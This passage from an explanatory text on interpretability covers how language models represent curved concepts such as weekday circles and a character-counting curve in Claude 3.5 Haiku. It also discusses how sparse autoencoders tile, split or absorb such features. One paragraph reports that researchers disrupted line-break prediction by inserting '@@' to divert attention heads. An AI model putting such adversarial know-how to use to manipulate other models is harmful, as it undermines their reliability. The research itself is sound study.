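Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find concepts represented as circles. They grouped decoder directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed each activation using only the latents in one group, and plotted the results along their principal components, the axes of greatest variance. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too.

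The ring usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity and set the ring's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the product of the two scores (with the mixture index reversed) ranked the three rings 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the scores ranked one of the rings 105th. The scores can shorten a search, but a person still has to look at the plots.

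To test whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic.

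In the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the day's activation to a unit circle, with the seven days evenly spaced in order. They then replaced the activation's position on this circle with the ideal point for a different day and set everything else at that token to its average over all the prompts, so that only the angle on the circle identified the day. In early layers, this edit changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other day. The effect disappeared in later layers because, by layers 15 to 17, the model had copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

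The fit is weak evidence, because five adjustable weights can bring seven average activations close to almost any seven targets. The edit is better evidence, because it shows that two numbers are enough to encode the day of the week. It doesn't show that the model normally relies only on those two numbers, since the averaging removed any other representation of the day that the model might have used.

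An SAE trained without labels produced a plane comparable to the fitted one. The effect of each edit is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane gave −2.01 and the fitted plane gave −2.58. Applied two layers earlier, the same SAE plane gave −2.32 but the fitted plane gave only 0.03, which suggests that the fitted plane had partly adapted to quirks of layer 8.

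### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed example of a network computing with a curve comes from text with a fixed line width. A model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full, but its input is tokens of varying length, without character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

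When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variance took six dimensions. A linear formula fitted to the activations still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This accuracy doesn't show that the count is a single direction, because a linear formula can succeed on such a curve as long as some combination of the curve's coordinates rises steadily with the count.

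A curve in a few dimensions can represent the counts from 1 to 150 with activations of about equal length while still separating neighbouring counts. If the counts were evenly spaced along one ray, the activation for 150 would be 150 times as long as the one for 1, but the network rescales activations before each layer processes them, which removes most differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

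Extra dimensions allow a curve to place neighbouring values further apart. If 150 counts are spaced evenly around an ordinary circle, neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. In six dimensions, the point can travel around three circles at once, at one, two and three times the original speed. If it is then scaled back to its original distance from the origin, the distance between neighbours grows by a factor of √(14/3), or about 2.2, which puts them 5.2 degrees apart.

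The drawback is interference between counts that are further apart. Two counts 74 degrees apart on the original circle now have a cosine similarity of −0.44, but at 127 degrees the similarity rises back to just above zero. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, which they call ringing, in Haiku's own curve. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the others. They argue that a rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinct.

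Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, then compare the count with the line width. A head takes the dot product of a vector computed from the current token and one computed from each earlier token, and takes the most information from the tokens with the largest products. The token for the previous line break represents the width of its line on a second, similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the product is largest when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. If the count and the width were each represented as a single number, their product would grow with either one and would not peak where they match.

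One such head is not enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. The model uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to another curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

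Removing the six-dimensional count subspace seriously impaired the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on its last line, the researchers replaced the activation's position in this subspace with the average for other counts, and this alone changed whether the model broke the line. They also used the mechanism to find a way to fool the model. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

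T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found curves similar to Haiku's in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, but only a weak one in GPT-2, which rarely breaks lines correctly. The replication includes no interventions. Its curves are simpler than Haiku's, with three dimensions capturing more than 93% of the variance in every model except GPT-2. They make one turn in about 155 characters, but all the test lines were wrapped at 150, so the length of the turn may reflect the range of positions tested.

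### Can a projection create a curve?

The same doubt applies to any curve that researchers find by varying one quantity in a fixed prompt. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They filled in templates such as "They are {age} years old." with 99 ages, 150 temperatures, 199 years, 420 combinations of weekday and time, and about 900 colour codes, then plotted the main components of the layer 19 activations at the last token. The days formed a circle, the years a helix, and the colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. A table lists age and temperature as lines, which probably means paths with two ends rather than loops, since the main text describes the plotted shapes as curved.

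They then moved activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of related words changed smoothly.

Principal component analysis can turn almost any gradual change into a curve. A random walk in thousands of dimensions takes independent steps and has no meaningful shape, but its projection onto the first principal component follows roughly half a cosine wave over time, and its projection onto the second follows roughly a full one. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the two against each other gives roughly a parabola. Together they account for about 76% of the variance. An arc for age or temperature therefore shows little more than a gradual change in the activations as the number rises.

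A ring in calendar order is harder to get by chance. Seven items can go around a ring in 360 orders, not counting reversals, and twelve items in about 20 million. But a ring will appear whenever neighbours are similar and the last item resembles the first, whether or not the network uses the arrangement.

In mathematics, the word "manifold" has a strict definition that includes smoothness. Bhalla and colleagues call the term "partly convention" and "partly hope", and consider it an open question whether real representations fit the definition.

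Two control experiments suggest that these shapes are not just artefacts of the analysis. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) uses labels to fit activations to a proposed shape, then repeats the fit with the labels shuffled. Shuffling made the fit to a circle much worse for dates, so the method does not fit a circle well regardless of the labels. For time of day, it made only a slight difference in one of the models. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses the curve-detecting neurons of Inception-v1 to test whether a dictionary can add ripples of its own. When a plain circle with added noise went through the dictionary, the higher-frequency ripples stayed at the noise level. Those in the network's real responses were about a hundred times stronger.

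### Steering along the curve

As with single latents, we need an intervention to find out whether the network uses the shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on curves in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged its layer-28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

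Along the curve, the outputs went through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. For weekdays, the total departure from the model's normal outputs was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. The gap was similar for months, letters and ages, and averaged a factor of 2.8. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast for activations that encode a probability distribution.

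This comparison does not settle whether the days occupy a curve. A path drawn through the average activation for Tuesday will produce "Tuesday" at that point even if the seven days have seven unrelated directions, and a straight line between two unrelated directions would also skip the other five. If the model read the day from the angle on a flat circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday should not skip the days between them. It passes close to the centre, at 22% of the radius, but for about 29% of its length the angle belongs to Tuesday or Wednesday. A jump from Monday to Thursday is therefore, if anything, a little surprising for a flat circle. Layer 28 is also only four layers from the end of the model, where activations should resemble the outputs anyway. Two separate directions would also produce the smooth change that Bhalla and colleagues saw between neighbouring days, as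 one fades out and the other fades in.

The reverse experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a natural sequence of outputs and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This match was not guaranteed, because many activations could have produced the same outputs.

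Continuity would favour one curved feature over seven neighbouring ones. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests checking whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a version of this check on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. The question is still open, however. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday shape with steering, times of day and natural text, and its title describes the shape as spokes rather than a ring.

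The evidence for a curve being a single object is strongest for the counting curve. An attention head that has to work at every line width needs one rotation that takes each count to a slightly larger one. This is possible only if the counts lie on a common curve and the rotation moves points along it. Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the model's weights, which do not depend on the choice of prompts.

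### Is a circle still a linear representation?

Olah argues that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. He writes that the definition in the 2022 paper on toy models, which he co-wrote, conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He now keeps only the second claim. By this definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning.

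A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. Each point on the circle then lies on a ray from the origin, and the points along one ray represent the same day, such as Tuesday, at different strengths. Together, the rays form a cone like the one Engels and colleagues saw. A single direction is still enough to detect or add Tuesday, but there are infinitely many rays, and none is a more natural unit than the others. A code in which doubling the length of an activation turned Tuesday into Wednesday would not meet both conditions.

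Engels and colleagues accept this reading in a footnote, where they call their circles linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. The evidence therefore counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept is one direction, but not against the broader form.

The difference still matters for SAEs, which need several latents to cover a circle on either reading. The interpretability company Goodfire, where much of Bhalla and colleagues' work took place, rejects the one-dimensional claim in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, writing that straight lines are not the universal "atoms" of neural cognition.

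### How common are curved concepts?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many concepts occupy a curve. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples and could not tell why. Their clustering may have missed some, others may need more than two dimensions, and some high-scoring groups may have a meaning nobody recognised. There may also be few examples to find.

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models. They base this on nine sets of prompts or texts, nearly all about concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, formality and sentence length. This is decent evidence that such concepts often form paths or surfaces, but it doesn't show what share of a model's concepts do so. Many things SAE latents respond to, such as Arabic script, have no obvious continuum.

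The geometry also varies among ordered quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared several of them in three models. The nesting depth of brackets was nearly one-dimensional, apart from an outlier at depth zero. The row number in a table took up one to four dimensions, depending on the model. The size of a number took up four or five, and the projected points showed no clear order. Linear probes did well on all these tasks, so the differences could not be seen from their accuracy. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* found circles, lines and clusters among time-related features.

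Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, measured curvature as the ratio of the distance along the data to the straight-line distance, which is 1 for a flat space. The ratio varied considerably between concepts, and their curved steering method outperformed straight steering most clearly where the ratio was high. For concepts with a ratio near 1, a single direction may be an adequate description.

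Most known examples are flat maps or one-dimensional curves, perhaps partly because of how people have searched. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere according to their positions in the night sky, and describes this as the first irreducible curved feature of more than one dimension. In a two-dimensional plot, like those Engels and colleagues searched, a sphere would look like a filled disc, with stars from opposite sides of the sky overlapping.

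## How does a dictionary of straight directions represent a curve?

An active latent adds some multiple of one fixed direction, so on its own it can only produce points on a straight ray. A circle has no straight parts, but an SAE can still reconstruct one by mixing a few directions at every point or by giving each stretch of the circle its own latent. Which it does depends on the penalty, the encoder and how many latents may fire at once.

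### A circle worked by hand

Take activations spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and ignore everything else the network represents. Three decoder directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point exactly. For a point at angle θ from w₁, on the way to w₂, the reconstruction is

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂, with z₁ = sin(120° − θ)/sin 120° and z₂ = sin θ/sin 120°.

The third latent stays at zero, so at most two are active at once. All three directions are needed because latent values cannot be negative, and sums of positive multiples of only two directions reach less than half the plane. The same three directions stored three separate features in the toy example of superposition, so we cannot tell from the directions alone whether a network has three features or one circle.

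Now suppose that only one latent can be active at a time. The best reconstruction is then the closest point on the nearest direction's ray. If the original point is φ degrees away from that direction, the error is sin φ. The second column below gives the square of this error, averaged over the circle. The other columns are for exact reconstruction with two latents and give the sum of the two latents' values, which the original SAE objective penalizes.

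| Directions | Mean squared error, one active | Average total, two active | Largest total, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.65 | 2 |
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 8.7% | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 120 | 0.02% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one active latent, ten times as many directions cut the squared error about a hundredfold. When two latents may be active and the error is already zero, extra directions still lower the loss. At the point halfway between two of the three directions, both latents have the value 1, for a total of 2. Adding a direction that points there would reduce the total to 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 on this total, and allowing for shrinkage, the lowest possible loss at that point is 0.19 with the two latents and 0.0975 with the single dedicated latent.

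Going from three directions to twelve removes nearly all of the excess, and adding more can remove only the last 2%. A penalty on L0 also favors more directions. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but each active latent not used for the circle can represent something else in the same activation.

### Does training really add the extra latents?

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version of this argument for a concept that fills a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. The proof starts with d perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Shrinkage leaves an error of λ along each active direction, so the total error has length λ√d where all d are active. A new direction pointing along that error has a dot product of λ√d with it. Any direction whose dot product with the error is above λ lowers the loss, so the original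 d directions are not a minimum when d is at least 2. The paper estimates that adding directions stops lowering the loss only at about (t/λ)^(d−1) directions. If t is ten times λ, that is roughly ten directions for a circle and a thousand for a sphere in four dimensions.

The proof assumes the best possible code for every activation, and a trained encoder may not produce it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ReLU SAEs trained on a plain circle spread their latents along it, and the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

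The likely reason is the encoder, where a latent fires only if a dot product exceeds a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.966 fires only within 15 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it fires up to 61 degrees away, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. No nonzero threshold selects the same range of angles at every radius. Latents along the two axes avoid this problem because their thresholds are zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest values, and doubling the activation need not change which ones those are, so it can divide a cone by angle more easily.

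This is a serious objection to the idea that the L1 penalty alone makes SAEs cut curves into many pieces, since the rings of days and months in GPT-2 vary in radius. SAEs still used more than two latents per dimension for those rings. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years in the clusters that Engels and colleagues found. The counts for days and months are fairly close to one latent per name, as we would also see if each name were a separate feature. The 10 latents for years cannot be one per year, because the ring covers a century.

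### What would it mean to capture a curve?

Bhalla and colleagues set up a framework for cases like these. They describe an activation as a sum over the few concepts present:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold for concept i, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and fᵢ places it in activation space. This model is called an additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

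They adopt the model as a working assumption and do not claim that networks obey it. At least one case does not fit it neatly. The LessWrong post *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces most of *The Shape of Beliefs*, in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a long list of random numbers and its activations reflect an estimate of their mean and spread. When one of these quantities is held fixed and the other varies, the activations follow a curve. Adding the two curves predicts the activations well near where they cross and badly far from it. One could still treat mean and spread as a single two-dimensional surface, but not as two manifolds that add.

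A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle is one-dimensional, since an angle specifies any point on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane. A helix is also one-dimensional but requires three dimensions. If the smallest flat space containing a manifold has k dimensions, subspace capture means that one fixed group of at most k SAE latents, with all others switched off, can reconstruct every point on the manifold to within an error ε.

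The definition allows two latents for a circle, which is stricter than it seems. If the circle is centred on the origin, two latents with non-negative values can explain at most three quarters of its variance, and they approach that limit only when their directions are nearly opposite and their values are very large. A fairer target for a real SAE would be between k + 1 and 2k latents.

Bhalla and colleagues then prove a recovery theorem for an idealized encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction most aligned with whatever is still unexplained and refits all the values after each pick. If the dictionary contains k directions spanning the manifold's flat space, its coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, this encoder captures the manifold with an error of about the same size.

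The coherence condition is hard to meet. It requires the largest overlap between any two directions to be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/11 (about 0.09) for a six-dimensional curve like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. A random dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions already has a largest overlap of about 0.12, and trained dictionaries contain much closer pairs. Even the three directions that rebuild a circle exactly have a coherence of 1/2. The theorem also assumes that the spanning group exists. It gives conditions under which capture would follow, but does little to show whether training produces a dictionary that meets them.

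### Capture, shattering and dilution

If an SAE gives a manifold more latents than it needs, it no longer has to use the same ones everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which are easy to picture on the circle:

- Capture: a small fixed group, say four latents along the axes, rebuilds the whole circle.
- Shattering: twelve latents divide the circle into arcs of 30 degrees, and only one fires at a time.
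- Dilution: each of the twelve latents fires over an arc of 120 degrees, so four are active at any point. The active set changes gradually as the point moves, and no small group covers the circle.

They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. The idea comes from neuroscience, where place cells in the hippocampus each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and together they encode its location. Artificial networks can tile without an autoencoder, as in Inception-v1, where each curve-detecting neuron specializes in one orientation. Fel, Kowal and Byun regard these orientations as one continuous range of angles, and show in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that both the neurons and the latents of SAEs trained on them split it up.

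Bhalla and colleagues began with artificial data to see which regime training produces. They made six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They gave each of the 48 shapes a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, then built each data point by adding one point from each of four shapes and a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active.

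To test whether a few latents capture a shape, they pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose decoder direction explains the most of what the earlier picks left unexplained. They then switch off every other latent and measure how much of the shape's true contribution the chosen latents reconstruct. A score near 1 with only k latents means those latents capture the shape.

The score peaked when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, latents responded to several unrelated shapes. When many more were active, redundant latents responded to each shape, and individual latents became less specific. Bhalla and colleagues call the case with few active latents shattering, although a latent that responds to several unrelated shapes differs considerably from the picture of one latent per patch.

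A peak at four active latents is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of capture. Four of these shapes together take up about ten dimensions on average, so capturing them all would take about ten active latents. With only four active, each shape gets roughly one, and activating one latent at a time from a group of two cannot trace a circle. The peak is probably the best available compromise and well short of a perfect score.

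The data are also easier to work with than a language model's. The flat spaces containing the 48 shapes have about 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so the data don't meet the paper's own definition of superposition, which requires the total to exceed the number available. The shapes interfere with one another only because their orientations are random.

### What the SAEs did in Llama

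The same team then trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile. They compared five types: standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most of the SAEs had about 64, 128 or 256 latents active. They list 25 SAEs and analyzed the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

For concepts such as temperature, colour, age and weekday, Bhalla and colleagues again picked latents one at a time and tracked how much variance the chosen group explained. The explained variance kept rising well past k latents before it levelled off. These SAEs therefore do not represent a concept with a compact group of latents, and the researchers place them in the dilution regime.

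That conclusion is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Non-negative latents need more than k directions even in the best case. The researchers knew exactly what each shape contributed to the artificial data, but nobody knows this for Llama, so anything else that varies among the prompts can count as part of the concept and require more latents. The published curve averages over all concepts and SAE types, which hides any concept that an SAE did capture.

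The evidence for patches comes from plotting each latent's value against position along the manifold, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Many latents in Llama have smooth bumps that cover part of the range and overlap with their neighbours' bumps. On the temperature curve, according to Goodfire, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one about extreme heat fires at the other. When Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the weekday circle and coloured each by its strongest latent, different days fell in different latents' regions. TopK latents divided the space by angle, while latents trained with the L1 penalty divided it with straight cuts, as expected from how each kind of encoder determines which latents fire.

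The tuning curves for years look different. Most of the SAEs learned latents for the final digit, along with others that carry information about the decade. A final-digit latent fires once every ten years, such as on 1907, 1917 and 1927, rather than on one stretch of the timeline. Tokenization could explain this. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, and Llama 3.1 splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so the last token of "1927" is "7". A latent for that token would produce the same pattern. The SAE may be splitting a year into two simpler parts, in which case a helix of years would be the sum of a cycle of digits and a slower movement through the decades.

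### Finding the latents that belong together

If a curve is spread over a dozen latents, a reader needs a way to find them all. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose decoder directions were similar. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by how they fire, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

They first reduce the code to on and off, setting sᵢ to +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model assigns each pattern of firing a probability:

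p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i fires overall. The first sum includes each pair of latents once, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For only two latents, J is a quarter of the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the product of the counts where they agree divided by the product of the counts where they disagree. The invented pair from the phi coefficient example earlier has an odds ratio of 197, so its coupling is about 1.3.

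With more latents, the coupling between two of them measures the association that remains after accounting for all the others. Suppose latents for "tide" and "sand" fire together only because each tends to fire when a latent for beaches does. Their phi coefficient would be positive, but their coupling would be zero. The model is useful mainly because it separates direct links from indirect ones, which a raw count of joint firing mixes together.

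The sign of the couplings between latents differs between the regimes. Couplings are positive when latents capture a manifold, because they fire together everywhere on it, and negative when latents shatter it, because each fires on a different part. In dilution, latents on the same stretch have positive couplings and those on distant stretches have negative ones. The method therefore ignores the sign and groups latents by the strength of their couplings. It then keeps a group only if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its codes.

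On the artificial data, this method sorted the latents by shape without labels, and the groups reproduced the shapes. The grouping was cleanest with 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the roughly ten dimensions of a typical data point than the peak at four is. But Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. They acknowledge that mixed signs make groups harder to recover, and they find real SAEs in the dilution regime.

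Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect when latents are rare. Suppose each weekday latent fires on one token in 3,500. Two unrelated latents that rare would fire together about once in 12 million tokens, so never seeing two weekday latents fire together is almost no evidence that they exclude each other unless the sample is much larger than that. Prompts that all mention a day would make the exclusion visible at once, but choosing such prompts requires already knowing about the manifold.

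In earlier work, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B that fire together more often than chance. They found that most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters, which mapped out interpretable subspaces. The clusters were smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. This kind of search would miss a shattered manifold, because its latents tend not to fire together.

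### Why did similarity of direction fail?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of scoring pairs of latents: cosine similarity of decoder directions, the probability that one fires given that the other does, the correlation of their values, pointwise mutual information, and Ising couplings. They took the three best latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether scores were high for pairs from the same manifold and low for pairs from different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation did not.

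Cosine similarity can fail to group latents that represent the same circle. If twelve latents are spaced 30 degrees apart, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but latents at least 90 degrees apart have a similarity of 0 or below, reaching −1 for opposite latents. If four latents instead point in both directions along the circle's two axes, every pair is either perpendicular or opposite, with a similarity of 0 or −1.

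Yet Engels and colleagues found their rings by clustering directions, which probably worked because those rings lie on cones. If every weekday direction makes an angle of 30 degrees with a shared axis, no two are more than 60 degrees apart, so every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. That is far above what chance would produce, so the whole ring can fall into one cluster. The method should fail for a wide cone or a flat circle.

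The comparison involves only nine latents, with nine pairs inside the manifolds and 27 between them, and the resulting grids are judged by eye. The choice of latents also seems to put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the three best latents were chosen one at a time, as before, each was picked for explaining what the earlier picks had not. A latent pointing in the same direction as an earlier one would explain little more and would seldom be chosen, so the procedure favours latents with different directions before their similarity is measured.

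The comparison also doesn't show that the Ising model is needed, because conditional probability did about as well. Conditional probability requires only a count for each pair of latents, whereas fitting the Ising model's couplings among 32,768 latents means estimating over half a billion numbers that all depend on one another.

The Ising method, applied to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers already knew about. Encouragingly, it also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision a scientific passage describes. But Bhalla and colleagues report no intervention on this manifold, so we do not know whether the model uses it. Goodfire expects purpose-built architectures to be more efficient than sorting an SAE's latents afterwards.

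### Can tiling explain the known troubles of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains three common complaints: repeated training yields different dictionaries, steering with a single latent is weak or erratic, and automatic descriptions of latents are often poor. They tested part of the explanation for unstable dictionaries and supported the rest mostly by argument.

SAE features may be unstable because a curve has many equally good tilings, so different training runs can learn different ones. For example, rotating a set of evenly spaced directions around a perfect circle leaves the loss unchanged. But the experiment compared different types of SAE, not repeated runs of one type. The decoder directions of different SAEs matched poorly, while their codes matched well on inputs from a single manifold. This is consistent with the explanation, but any two SAEs that reconstruct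 a curve accurately must both encode the position along it somehow.

The circle also suggests that tiling can explain only some of the mismatch between runs. If two runs each tile a circle with twelve evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 15 degrees of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. With four directions each, the nearest match can be 45 degrees away, which lowers the minimum to 0.71. Finer tiling of a circle therefore makes two runs look more alike. Large mismatches would have to come from capture, where any rotated basis works, or from manifolds with too many dimensions for the latents to cover closely. Bhalla and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would check whether latents on known manifolds are less reproducible than other latents.

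Steering by adding a single direction can move a point off the curve. In a simple example, seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one. Adding a vector of length four in Tuesday's direction to Monday's point turns it 42 of the 51 degrees towards Tuesday, but leaves it 4.7 times as far from the centre as any of the days. Reaching Tuesday's point on the circle requires reducing Monday's direction while adding Tuesday's.

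There is less direct evidence about steering with single SAE latents. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues used them in their steering experiments. Raval and colleagues found that different regions of activation space require different steering directions, which fits the idea that one direction is only locally correct.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each SAE latent corresponded to at most one concept, while each concept was spread over many latents, which is roughly what tiling would predict. Steering a single latent still generally affected several concepts. Moving off one curve would not obviously cause that, so at least some of the trouble with steering seems to have another source. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the crowding of other decoder directions around an SAE latent partly predicts how much steering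 the latent needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value for Gemma 2 and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. Local geometry evidently matters, but decoder directions can be crowded together even where there is no curve.

The claim about automatic descriptions has the least support. Bhalla and colleagues argue that inspecting directions in isolation will yield no meaning, or a false one. Their temperature latents are a counterexample, since "Cold weather and its effects" is a sensible description of a latent that fires at the cold end, though it omits that the latent belongs to a scale. Someone could test the claim by comparing the accuracy of descriptions for latents on and off known manifolds, or by checking whether describing a whole group better predicts when its members fire.

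## Why do features split, or stay silent where they should fire?

The latents that tile a curve divide a continuous range at arbitrary boundaries. SAEs also split concepts that form a clear hierarchy, and then no single latent may fully capture the general concept.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described the first well-known case of what they called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents for their small language model, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents replaced it. One fired on letters in base64 text, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters.

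The three subtypes of "base64" help to predict the next token. After the token "7", for example, the next token cannot be "8", because the tokenizer would have joined the two into "78", so it helps to know that the current token is a digit. But a person listing the features of text would probably keep "base64" and put the three subtypes under it, whereas the larger dictionary has only the subtypes.

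Features can also split when the data have no subtypes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a binary feature split across at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme.

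### The word "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a token, a property for which the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters, and for each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction of the activation. Then they looked for latents in Gemma Scope that detected the same letters.

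One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it didn't fire on the token "short", even though the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

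An intervention confirmed this. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. They named this feature absorption.

Ordinary splits are less of a problem than absorption because a reader can find the separate latents and state the rule that divides them. For example, one dictionary for layer 0 has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase L and another for tokens starting with an uppercase L. With absorption, the latent has exceptions that nobody could guess from the examples on which it fires most strongly. Someone using a latent to detect deception would see its correct detections but not the cases it missed.

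### How often does it happen?

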